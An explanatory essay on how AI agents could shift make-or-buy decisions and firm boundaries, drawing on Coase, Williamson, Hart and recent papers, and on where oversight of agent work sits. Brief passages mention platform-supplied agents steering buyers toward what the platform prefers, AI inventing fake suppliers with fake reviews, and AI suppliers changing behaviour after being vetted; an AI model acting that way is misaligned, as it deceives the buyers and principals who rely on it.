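# How AI agents could change the boundaries of firms and where oversight happens

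## Why firms exist, and who oversees what happens inside them

A firm's boundary separates the work done under its own direction from the work it buys from others. A hospital may run its own laundry or hire a laundry company, and a carmaker may press its own body panels or order them from a supplier. Economists call this choice a make-or-buy decision. Since the 1930s, they have explained it mainly by comparing the cost of organizing a task inside the firm with the cost of finding, contracting with and checking an outside supplier.

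AI agents could lower both the cost of buying from other firms and the cost of producing in-house. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by buying something, writing code or sending instructions. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. An agent can make buying cheaper by comparing a hundred suppliers overnight, and it can make in-house production cheaper by doing the work itself or helping a manager keep track of more of it. People who start from the same theory therefore make opposite forecasts. Some expect consolidation, in which agents bring more activity inside fewer, larger organizations. Others expect dispersal, in which activity moves out to many separately owned firms and agents that trade with one another.

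Whether a firm does work itself or buys it from a supplier also affects oversight. A manager can look into how another department does its work, while a customer usually sees only what the supplier delivers and any records the contract provides for.

### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Economists at the time described a system in which prices direct everything, so a resource moves to the use where it earns more. But a workman inside a company moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled a political version of the same puzzle. Lenin had said that the Russian economy would be run as one big factory, and many Western economists thought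 this impossible. Yet managers in the West were already running factories by plan, and some of those factories were extremely large.

The answer was that using a market has costs beyond the price paid. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what arrives and settle disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. An employment contract replaces a long series of such bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within agreed limits, in return for pay. This suits a buyer who wants a service over a long period but can't yet tell exactly what the work will involve, because the buyer, as employer, can fill in the details later.

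This argument alone does not explain why one firm does not run the whole economy. Coase replied that directing work inside a firm also has costs. As a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one tends to cost more to organize, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. Both problems grow when the work is spread over many places, when it is more varied, and when prices change often. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside would cost as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organize it. Competition is supposed to push firms toward that point, because a firm that coordinates at a higher cost than the alternatives will not last.

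The weakness of the argument is that it can explain almost anything firms do, because an economist can always suppose that transaction costs made it worthwhile. Williamson's *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) opens with this complaint, which came from the economist Stanley Fischer, and sets out to identify which transactions are expensive to carry out on a market and why.

### What makes a transaction expensive to buy

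Oliver Williamson proposed looking at three properties of a transaction: how uncertain the circumstances are, how often it recurs, and how far it requires investments that are worth little outside it, which economists call asset specificity. Suppose a supplier builds special equipment to make a component that only one manufacturer uses. Many suppliers can bid for the order at first, but once the equipment is built, neither side can easily leave. The supplier has no other good use for the equipment, and the manufacturer would pay more for a component made on general-purpose equipment. Any change in circumstances can then lead to haggling.

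Uncertainty makes such occasions more common. Frequency matters because a special arrangement has set-up costs, and a manufacturer who needs the component every week can recover them more easily than one who needs it once. So Williamson expected firms to buy standard goods on the market, bring recurrent and highly specific transactions under one owner, and use long-term contracts with some form of arbitration for many cases in between.

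The specific asset may also be knowledge. In one example, an imported machine for blowing light bulbs failed for a year in Hungary to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. Researchers had tested Williamson's framework more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly favourable results by his own account.

A second line of work, by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, starts from the observation that real contracts are incomplete because they do not cover every situation that can arise. In this theory, ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, called the residual control right. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper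 to mine but more expensive to burn, and nobody thought to specify ash content in the contract. In what economists call hold-up, the mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant.

The loss can occur long before any dispute. A power company that foresees the problem may build its plant halfway between several mines and pay more for transport every year. If it buys the mine instead, it can safely build next door, because it can order the cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But a mine manager who used to own the business then has less reason to look for improvements. As an owner, the manager could carry out a good idea and keep the gains. An employee needs permission, and the new owner can claim part of the gains in return. Whether the purchase makes sense depends on whether the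 power company's investment or the manager's matters more.

Hart also pointed out that Coase and Williamson treat a firm mainly as a place where a boss can tell people what to do, whereas in the property-rights theory control over things comes first. Buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager. The theory has since lost some of its standing, even with Hart, its founder. When he shared the 2016 Nobel prize, a writer on VoxEU observed that nearly all of his recent research had left residual control rights aside because of a theoretical objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. It seems safer to use the theory to ask who decides what a given contract leaves open than to predict precisely who will own what.

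Williamson (2009), in the Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, argued that a large owner cannot avoid these costs by promising to intervene in an acquired business only when that produces a gain, because nobody can enforce the promise. If such promises held, a merged firm could never do worse than two separate ones, and the largest firm would always win. But the owner controls the accounting system and can, within limits, set depreciation charges and internal prices so that profits move to the parent. The managers of the acquired business can also neglect equipment that is no longer theirs, and the neglect shows only later and is hard to prove.

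The third refinement concerns work that is hard to measure. Here the word "agent" needs some care, since economists use it for anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee working for a manager or a lawyer serving a client. In the simple model that Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, reviewed, the agent chooses an effort e, and the principal sees only a result x = e + ε, where ε is random noise. The principal pays αx + β, a commission on the result plus a fixed sum. A higher α makes the agent work harder, and it also makes the agent's income depend more on luck. The best commission rate is

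α* = 1 / (1 + r σ² c″)

where r stands for the agent's dislike of risk, σ² for the variance of the noise, and c″ for how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. The noisier the measure, the weaker the incentive should be.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the advice changes when the agent has several tasks. Suppose the principal can count quantity exactly but can hardly measure quality, and time spent on one is taken from the other. A strong reward for quantity then draws effort away from quality, so the principal should weaken it, even though the measure of quantity has no noise. If quality is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract may be a fixed wage. In their example, a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

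A fixed wage gives employees no strong reason to put the employer's task ahead of other work, so firms add rules such as set hours and a ban on working for competitors. Employers can impose these rules more easily on staff than on contractors, which is why firms tend to do hard-to-measure work in-house. Holmström pointed to studies of sales agents in the electronics industry that fit this pattern. Manufacturers were more likely to employ their own salespeople where performance was hard to evaluate or cooperation with colleagues mattered. Independent representatives were paid only by commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products. Holmström and Milgrom were explicit that their argument does not depend on owners being better at monitoring. Bringing a task inside the firm changes how the work is paid for and which rules apply to it, but does not automatically make it easier to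 observe.

### A worked make-or-buy decision

Williamson assumed that firms try to minimize the sum of production expense and transaction costs. For a firm that needs q tasks a year, this gives a simple inequality. The firm makes rather than buys when

F + mq < (p + t)q

where F is the fixed yearly cost of having its own operation, m the cost of each task done in-house, p the supplier's price per task, and t the transaction cost per task.

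Imagine an insurer that needs 10,000 damage claims assessed each year. All the figures, in dollars, are invented.

| Situation | Making | Buying | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 200,000 + 30 × 10,000 = 500,000 | (35 + 25) × 10,000 = 600,000 | Making |
| Agents lower only the transaction cost | 200,000 + 30 × 10,000 = 500,000 | (35 + 5) × 10,000 = 400,000 | Buying |
| Agents lower all the costs | 60,000 + 15 × 10,000 = 210,000 | (18 + 5) × 10,000 = 230,000 | Making |

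In the second row, the insurer closes its claims department. In the third row, it keeps the department even though the transaction cost is just as low, at 5 dollars, because agents have also made the department much cheaper to run. An observer who looked only at transaction costs would predict dispersal in both cases.

Whether the insurer switches from making to buying depends on how far each cost falls and how far apart they were at the start. Between the first row and the third, buying becomes cheaper by 370,000 and making by 290,000. Buying started out 100,000 more expensive, so it is still 20,000 more expensive in the third row. At first, the insurer would have switched if the transaction cost were under 15 dollars per claim. In the third row it must be under 3, so a fall from 25 to 5 is no longer enough.

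The choice also depends on volume. At the costs in the third row, an insurer with only 5,000 claims would pay 135,000 to make and 115,000 to buy, so it would buy. The same technology can therefore lead large and small firms to choose differently.

Coase's 1937 article names the telephone and the telegraph among the changes that tend to enlarge firms, since they make it cheaper to organize work at a distance. A footnote adds that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market by more.

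The inequality's single term t combines very different kinds of costs. An agent may cut the time spent finding suppliers and drafting contracts to almost nothing, but that would not make a specialized machine more useful to a second buyer or good judgment in a difficult claim easier to measure. A forecast about t therefore has to specify which of these costs will fall.

### Four things that people confuse

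The claim that AI will make companies "bigger" can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

**Firm size** is how much one firm does. Coase defined growth as bringing more transactions under the firm's direction, whereas statistics usually count employees or revenue. These measures can give different results. If the insurer replaces most of its assessors with agents that it runs itself, it has fewer employees but still handles all the claims it handled before.

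**Industry concentration** is the share of an industry's sales that goes to its few largest firms. In a growing market, every insurer can double in size without changing the industry's concentration.

**Vertical integration** means that one firm owns successive stages of production that separate firms could own. When a power company buys a coal mine, vertical integration increases, but neither industry becomes more concentrated. A merger of two coal mines makes the coal industry more concentrated without increasing vertical integration. Coase called that kind of merger a combination and reserved "integration" for mergers between firms that had previously traded with each other.

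**Centralization** concerns who decides inside a firm, and it can change without any change in ownership. In a department store, another example from the 1937 article, management can assign floor space to each section or let the sections bid for it, and the store is the same size either way. Whether better information moves decisions up to headquarters is a separate problem with its own formal models in economics.

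### Who watches on each side of the line

Managers, internal auditors (employees who check the firm's records and controls) and the board of directors oversee what happens inside a firm. Contracts, invoices, customers, courts and regulators provide other checks on its dealings with outsiders.

Suppose the insurer assesses claims in-house. A claims manager can open any file, ask why an assessor refused the claim and order a second look. Internal auditors can sample files, and the board can demand the results. These powers rest on an employer's legal right to tell an employee what to do and how to do it, which Coase treated as the essence of employment. An independent contractor owes a result and chooses how to reach it. The firm is also, in Williamson's words, "its own final court of ultimate appeal" in internal disputes. If the claims and finance departments disagree over who should bear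 the cost of a mistake, they take it to a common boss.

Now suppose the insurer hands the work to an outside company. The insurer's managers lose the right to direct the assessors, and they and the internal auditors can see the files only if the contract grants access. But the task now leaves evidence that outsiders can use, including a contract that lists duties, an invoice that states a price, and the supplier's own records. The supplier also has its own reasons to contest the insurer's version of events, and a court can decide which company was at fault. Public authorities may treat the task differently too. Coase noted that a sales tax applies to a purchase but not to the same work done within a firm. The change can be unwelcome for policyholders, because someone whose claim was wrongly refused may now face two companies that blame each other.

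A firm's boundary does not fully determine who oversees what. Regulators inspect the inside of many firms, and a law can hold an insurer responsible for what its supplier does. Internal overseers also can't reliably see what is going on inside a firm. They work largely from records that the firm itself produces, and those records can be wrong about the very things overseers need to check.

Holmström discussed Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' performance every day and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. As the sales goals became harder to meet, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts counted as sales in the daily figures and earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million. When the practice came to light, the bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees were fired or resigned, and the chief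 executive resigned. Few firms measure their staff so closely, and the measurement contributed to the misconduct.

With AI agents, a single request may cross a firm's boundary several times. An orchestrator is an agent or platform that receives a request and divides the work among other agents, tools or suppliers. An insurer's orchestrator might give a new claim to one of the firm's own agents, buy a repair estimate from another company's agent, and then have an in-house agent write the letter to the customer. The insurer's managers and auditors can examine the first and last steps directly, but they depend on a contract to oversee the estimate.

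Even for the in-house steps, it can be unclear where the firm ends. If the insurer rents the underlying AI model from a developer, the insurer still directs the agent's work, so by Coase's definition that work happens inside the firm. But the developer owns the model, so by Hart's definition it has the right to decide anything the rental contract leaves open, which might include when to replace the model with a new version. An internal auditor who wants to know why the agent refused a claim last spring may have to ask both companies.

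## The view that AI agents will disperse work across markets

Beyond the price of what it buys, a company using a market pays mostly for people's time. Purchasing staff look for suppliers, lawyers draft contracts, and someone checks the invoices. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues in the 2026 volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, starts from this observation. AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor the other side at a very low marginal cost (the cost of doing a task one more time). Once agents do these tasks well, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect "significant shifts" in make-or-buy decisions.

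The chapter leaves the direction of those shifts open and mostly concerns consumers and online platforms. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh drew on it in a lecture, *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026), and was more explicit that the result could be dispersal.

### How agents lower each cost

A person looking for a supplier contacts a few and stops. An agent can request quotes from hundreds at once, read every review and watch prices for months without taking anyone away from other work.

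How much this helps depends on how easily the buyer can say what it wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner cares mainly about price and speed, with buying one, where the commute, schools, layout and many other things matter. When many things matter, small errors in an agent's understanding of what its principal wants add up. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" of people search an unlimited pool of other clones for a match. If enough characteristics matter, even slightly inaccurate clones find a worse match than a person who meets just two candidates. Agents should therefore cut search costs most for goods that a buyer can specify in a few lines. According to Williamson, firms already tend to buy such goods on the market.

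An agent has little reason to hurry a negotiation because its main constraint is computing power. It can open talks earlier, hold many at once and continue them for longer. In the chapter's example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Bargaining also becomes worthwhile for purchases so small that a person would accept the listed price.

Software from separate companies also has to agree on formats. One system may write a date as month-day-year while another expects year-month-day. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) treat reconciling such formats as a modern counterpart to bargaining. Customers used to buy specialist AI software for accounting or law as one package because joining separate components cost more than the package's premium. An agent can now act as "the integrator the customer was previously unwilling to hire", which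 lets the customer choose components from different firms.

The cost of legal drafting and review has fallen sharply, at least in theory. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that an agent working on a benchmark of legal matters cost 81 cents per matter in computing, and estimates that a lawyer would take 12.6 hours, at a cost of $4,399. But the agent isn't accurate enough to work without a supervising lawyer. At the $349 hourly rate used in the comparison, one hour of that lawyer's review costs about 430 times as much as the agent's work. A client's savings therefore depend mostly on how much checking the work needs.

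Language models can do some checking cheaply. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared them with people who review law firms' invoices. The people cost $4.17 to $4.47 per invoice, and the most expensive model cost 13 cents. But an invoice shows only what the supplier billed. The quality of the advice is much harder to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's reason for keeping hard-to-measure work in-house still applies.

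Agents can also make suppliers harder to check. In *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith points out that AI that can research a company's reputation can also invent a company, with a website and satisfied customers. Even an honest AI supplier may behave differently a month after the buyer vets it, so the buyer has to check again. If verification becomes expensive enough, Smith expects companies to grow larger, because they may be able to establish trust internally at a lower cost. Shahidi and colleagues would answer with digital identities that carry verified credentials and a record of past dealings. These would make a fake supplier easier to spot but would help less with a real one whose behavior changes.

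### Whose agent does the buying

People compare prices for gas grills only because they want a good grill, so they use an agent either to choose better or to choose about as well with far less effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where people already pay an intermediary, such as a realtor or a headhunter, or where a large platform exists because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other. They also expect agents to make purchases that nobody would have attempted before, and think this may matter more.

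In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild agrees about the early stages but expects a different pattern once companies rebuild their work around agents. Trades worth less than a cent could then become common, because no person would have to approve each one. He also distinguishes agents that assist from agents that transact. A buyer can compare an agent's shortlist with what they would have found alone, but an agent that signs the contract can do much more damage if it has misunderstood its principal.

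How agents affect firm boundaries depends a lot on who supplies them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many platforms, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors for use only on that platform. Either can be a generalist or specialize in one field, such as taxes or travel. The platform's agent needs less setup and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer buyers toward whatever the platform prefers to sell and may not consider offers elsewhere. A purchasing department with its own agent can quickly move an order to a rival marketplace, while one that relies on the marketplace's agent will find it harder to leave.

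The dispersal view depends on agents being able to work across platforms, which platforms have reasons to prevent. Some already use lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to keep outside agents away. Rothschild thinks consumers will eventually have their own agents that deal directly with businesses' agents, which could bring the cost of communication close to zero. Platforms can keep that cost high by blocking agents from communicating with anyone outside, and he accepts that these "walled gardens" persist partly because they lower the risks for their users. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, a technical survey from November 2026, cautiously predicts that in the near term agents will buy and provide services under explicit governance rather than trade with full autonomy.

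### Markets that used to be too expensive to run

Some of the best ways of matching buyers with sellers, or workers with employers, require more information than people are willing to provide. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every worker ranks all the employers, and every employer ranks all the workers. Each worker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to the next employer on their list, and this repeats until nobody has another application to make. In the final matching, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

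Few people will rank a thousand employers, but Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could do this from an ordinary-language description of what a person wants, and could notice preferences the person had never stated, such as a home buyer's liking for large windows. If the same method let companies find the right outside specialist for each project, they would have less reason to keep specialists on the payroll between projects.

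Agents could also ask questions that people avoid because asking would reveal too much. A jobseeker may not ask about maternity leave because she worries how the employer will interpret the question. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every permitted question, the employer can no longer infer anything about her from it. Companies face the same problem when requesting a quote would reveal their plans. Disney, for example, bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. But anonymity makes it harder to verify who is buying, so market designers would have to decide how much to allow.

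### The hourglass

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, describe the kind of organization that cheaper markets might produce. They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for such organizations. They picture the organization as an hourglass. At the top, an interface adapts to each user, turns a request into a plan and asks for confirmation before any step that the user cannot undo. At the bottom, many small, specialized agents compete to carry out the steps. The narrow waist between them consists of checks on permissions and results, and shared protocols, which are standard rules for how one program asks another to do something. One such protocol is the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. The firm is "headless" because the part that users see is separate from the part that does the work.

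The argument rests on how the cost of coordination grows. In slightly simplified notation, the total over a period is

C = aE + Σ (b k^γ + d q k²) + gT

where E is the number of technical connections that someone has to maintain, T is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over those tasks. For each task, k is the number of suppliers involved, and q is the share of them whose results have to be consistent with one another. The letters a, b, d and g stand for unit costs, and γ determines how fast routine checking grows as a task involves more suppliers.

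The clearest result is that a common standard reduces the number of connections suppliers need. Without one, every pair of suppliers may need its own connection, so 20 suppliers may need up to 190, and a 21st may add 20 more. With a standard, each supplier connects once, so 20 suppliers need 20 connections and a 21st adds one. This follows from counting, as long as everyone keeps to the standard and new versions work with old ones.

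The second term depends much more on assumptions. If γ is 0.5, b and d are both 1, and none of the results have to agree with each other, checking a task with 16 suppliers costs only twice as much as checking one with four. If a tenth of the suppliers have to agree (q = 0.1), it costs about eight times as much. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the hourglass to work where agents mostly read data or make reversible changes, and to fail for core financial ledgers, where every entry must agree with the others. They also accept that companies will find it hard to leave the system that holds their main records, which is a case of Williamson's asset specificity.

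They need γ to be below 1, which would mean that companies can reuse most of their tests from one combination of suppliers to the next. They admit that they assert this without deriving it, and the lemma they offer in support doesn't establish it. The lemma supposes that the cost of each extension to the library of tests grows slowly as tasks involve more suppliers. But for γ to be below 1, each extension has to cost less than the one before. If each costs even slightly more, the total grows faster than the number of suppliers.

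A bigger limitation is that the equation doesn't include an integrated firm. It compares networks of components with and without a shared standard, and a single company could own every component in either. A large insurer could connect its own agents through the same protocol and save just as much. Passing work between agents also creates problems, whoever owns the agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including lost context, drifting meanings and the effort of verification. The equation supports the claim that agents will split work into smaller pieces, but it doesn't show whether separate firms will own those pieces.

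### If management becomes cheaper too

Agents that monitor suppliers can also monitor departments, so they may also help firms grow. Hadfield and Koh argue that many limits on firm size come from human limits, such as how slowly people communicate, which agents may not share. Klein and Wieczorek agree that AI could support larger firms. They cite an older model of Williamson's in which each layer of management loses some control over the layer below, and say AI could reduce that loss.

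Klein and Wieczorek reply that the model treats a firm's knowledge as stable. In medicine, law, compliance and software, guidelines and tools change so fast that a company with many in-house capabilities must keep updating all of them. A specialist can spread the cost of each update over hundreds of clients and make it without waiting for the rest of a large organization. The company's own AI tools also fall behind as general models improve. In addition, the company can replace a poor supplier faster than a poor internal team. They conclude that firms will break up in fast-changing fields and may grow in slower ones, such as logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing.

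More frequent rule changes would favor specialists, which can spread the cost of updating software across many clients. Suppose each change costs $50,000 to work into a company's software. With four changes a year, a company pays $200,000 to keep up on its own, whereas a specialist with 100 clients needs to recover only $2,000 from each. With twelve changes, the figures are $600,000 and $6,000. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies computer vision, similarly concludes that where firms need the same standardized output, an outside supplier can pay the fixed cost of development once and serve them all. It also notes that such specialized suppliers generally did not exist yet.

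The knowledge argument has no equation behind it, and it has two weak points. A very large company can spread the cost of an update over as much work as the specialist does, so the advantage of buying is greatest for small and medium-sized firms. The argument also assumes that updating in-house tools stays expensive, but elsewhere in the same paper, Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to make narrow software so cheap to build that companies will write it for one purpose and then throw it away. If they are right, a company facing a new rule might have its agents write a new tool. The specialist would then need some other advantage, such as data from many clients or a willingness to accept liability for mistakes.

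### Crowded markets and hidden prices

People send more messages when sending them takes almost no time or effort. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could cause what economists call congestion by flooding employers with tailored job applications, which would raise the cost of screening and make the right candidate harder to find.

Something similar has already happened on the employers' side. Wiles and Horton's *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* reports a large field experiment in which randomly chosen employers on an online labor market were offered an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. Jobseekers struggled to recognize this because effort on a post no longer showed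 that an employer was serious, and they wasted time on applications. The experiment took place in mid-2023, when such tools were still new.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that language models have also made jobseekers' writing less informative to employers. Some people may stay out of the market. In an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, described in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would do the matching. Leigh mentioned a case outside the job market, in which agents make it easier both to apply for permission to build housing and to object to such applications.

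One remedy is to charge a fee in place of the effort that agents have removed. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that employers could pay ten cents or a dollar. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. A fee wastes less than the effort it replaces, since someone receives the money, while hours spent on a cover letter are lost. But it also gives more power to the platform that collects it.

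Nearly all of this evidence comes from hiring, and a manufacturer that chooses among six known suppliers doesn't face the same congestion. A crowded job market also makes it harder for a company to recruit its own staff, so congestion isn't clearly an argument for doing work in-house.

Sellers may also respond to better-informed buyers by making prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists had expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest this was because searching still took people's time, which became more valuable as they became more productive. Agents largely remove that obstacle, so they may reduce price differences more than search engines did. But if an agent finds the product that best suits a buyer, the buyer may be less willing to switch to a cheaper one, and price differences could persist or grow.

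### Many firms, few models

Thousands of small suppliers could end up depending on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt for particular uses. Training one has a high fixed cost. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful suppliers of agents will have to build their own. If they do, the market for agents will probably become about as concentrated as the market for models. Klein and Wieczorek themselves predict a few huge orchestrators and many tiny specialists, with integrated firms squeezed out between them.

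Hydari and Muzaffar doubt that open standards will keep orchestrators from becoming too powerful. Even with a common protocol, an orchestrator that controls the screen where users make their requests can build its own version of a supplier's service, send the requests to a competing supplier, or study the traffic to learn what customers want. Contracts can help a little, since the major AI companies' business terms already exclude training on customers' data by default. Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require systems to work together and to guarantee access to essential infrastructure. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their hourglass depends on neutral control of the standards.

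The dispersal view concerns who owns the stages of production, so concentration among model developers does not by itself refute it. A thousand firms that rent models from one developer are still a thousand firms. The view becomes weaker if the developer also controls which of those firms customers can find and then starts competing with them. Work that had moved out to small suppliers would then move back inside a large firm, though a different one from the firm that used to do it.

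### What dispersal would look like in the data

If this view is right, companies should make more contracts per unit of output. Counting them will take some care, because an agent may split one order into a thousand payments, and a company's own agents may exchange messages that look like orders. Only purchases from separately owned firms would count as dispersal.

If this view is right, companies would also own fewer stages of production. They would close or sell departments and buy the same services from other firms, so their purchases from other firms would rise relative to their sales. A fall in employment alone would not be enough to support the view.

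Relationships with suppliers should also become shorter, since agents make it easier to find a replacement and connect to it. If companies buy more but stay with the same suppliers for years, agents have probably made it easier to find suppliers but not to leave them.

Klein and Wieczorek expect these changes to appear first in fields such as law, medicine and software, and consolidation in logistics or manufacturing would not count against their view. They also propose a test that a company could run on its own records, though they have not yet run it. If the hourglass works, engineers should need about as much time to connect the fiftieth supplier as the fifth, and the cost of coordination per task should stay roughly level as suppliers join.

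## The view that AI agents will consolidate work in larger organizations

A head office can't run a distant branch well if it knows little about what happens there. Coase saw this kind of problem as one reason firms stop growing. People who expect consolidation think AI agents will let firms grow larger by collecting what local staff know and working through all of it at once.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the most developed version of the argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, but their predictions do not include vertical integration. They also warn that economic power may bring political power with it.

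### Hayek's point about local knowledge

The chapter's title echoes *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek replied that no board could have that information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which trucks are about to leave half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which surplus stock could cover a shortage. People often can't put such knowledge into words, or can't pass it on before it goes out of date, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

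The same reasoning applies inside a company. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig, who listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Brynjolfsson stated the principle as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." An organization can do this by letting the person who has the knowledge decide, or by sending the knowledge to the person who decides. Hayek thought that sending the knowledge was mostly impossible. The chapter examines what happens to ownership if AI makes it possible.

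### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build on the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore. Suppose two managers each run a café and a headquarters works with both. The three first settle who owns the cafés. Each then makes investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and divide the gains.

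They divide the gains by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. The managers can't team up without headquarters. A manager's reward for a little extra effort is then the sum of three parts:

- 1/3 of what the effort adds when all three work together
- 1/6 of what it adds when only this manager and headquarters work together
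- 1/2 of what it adds when the manager works alone

All three work together in the end, whoever owns the cafés. The second and third parts describe what would happen if talks broke down, which affects how the parties split the gains and therefore how much effort is worth making beforehand.

The business's coordination multiplier, λ, is the value an investment adds when both cafés are available to work together, divided by the value it adds when only one is available. If λ is 1.5, the investment adds 50% more value with both cafés. The business's local autonomy, α, is the share of an investment's value that a manager with a café could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the manager could achieve a fifth of that value.

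Let v be what the extra effort adds when the manager and headquarters have only that manager's café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the second part of the reward is λv/6, and the third is zero because a manager without a café produces nothing alone. If the managers own the cafés, the two parts are v/6 and αv/2. The first part is the same in both cases. Managers therefore have more reason to invest under central ownership if

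λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If λ exceeds 1 + 3α, the managers invest more too, so central ownership produces more in total. With α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. If managers could achieve nothing alone, α would be 0 and any gain from coordination would be enough.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary for a business to do better under central ownership. If λ is only 1.4, for example, the managers invest less under central ownership, but headquarters still invests more, and its investments may matter more than theirs.

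### When knowledge can move

Now suppose that a café is useless to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge, and that the manager can't pass this knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but falls out with one manager, it can use only one café. The second part of the other manager's reward therefore loses the multiplier and is v/6 whoever owns the cafés. Headquarters also has the same incentives either way. But managers who own their cafés still get the extra αv/2, so local ownership is better however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion applied to ownership.

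If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own each café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition goes back to λ > 1 + 3α. In this model, AI removes an obstacle to central ownership, but central ownership still isn't better for every business. The condition might hold for two cafés that share a kitchen and a delivery van, but not for two in distant cities that share only a name.

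Transferring this sort of knowledge used to be slow. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, retells how engineers at Matsushita tried to build a bread-making machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and X-rays of good and bad loaves didn't show why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months apprenticed to a hotel baker, learning a particular way to stretch and twist the dough. The team then needed another year to build the movement into the machine.

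A machine-learning system can learn a skill from examples without anyone describing it. Ide and Talamàs call the resulting knowledge "codifiable to machines but not humans". A company can copy this knowledge to another machine by copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that models find patterns no person could have found, for example in detecting fraud.

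The model assumes that managers will share what they know with headquarters. A manager who teaches a central system how to run the café gives up some bargaining power and so has less reason to learn anything new about the neighborhood. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for software that shares employees' knowledge, raises a similar concern about keeping everything on one central server. Writing knowledge down takes effort, and whether that effort deters people depends on how much they trust the organization. The proposal also cites a finding that monitoring meant to help employees develop is associated with more knowledge sharing, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct has no significant effect.

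A company avoids this problem when its sales records already contain the knowledge it needs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose analysts at headquarters may now know more about a store's customers than a local shopkeeper would. The problem is harder to avoid when the knowledge comes from conversations or years of practice.

### How much a headquarters can process

A headquarters that receives every fact may still be unable to use them all in time. The larger version of the model has N managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

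λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, this is again 1 + 3α. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed about 3.11 if headquarters can process four of them, but only 1.24 if it can process all ten. As before, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can read many hundreds of pages at once and look up further facts as needed.

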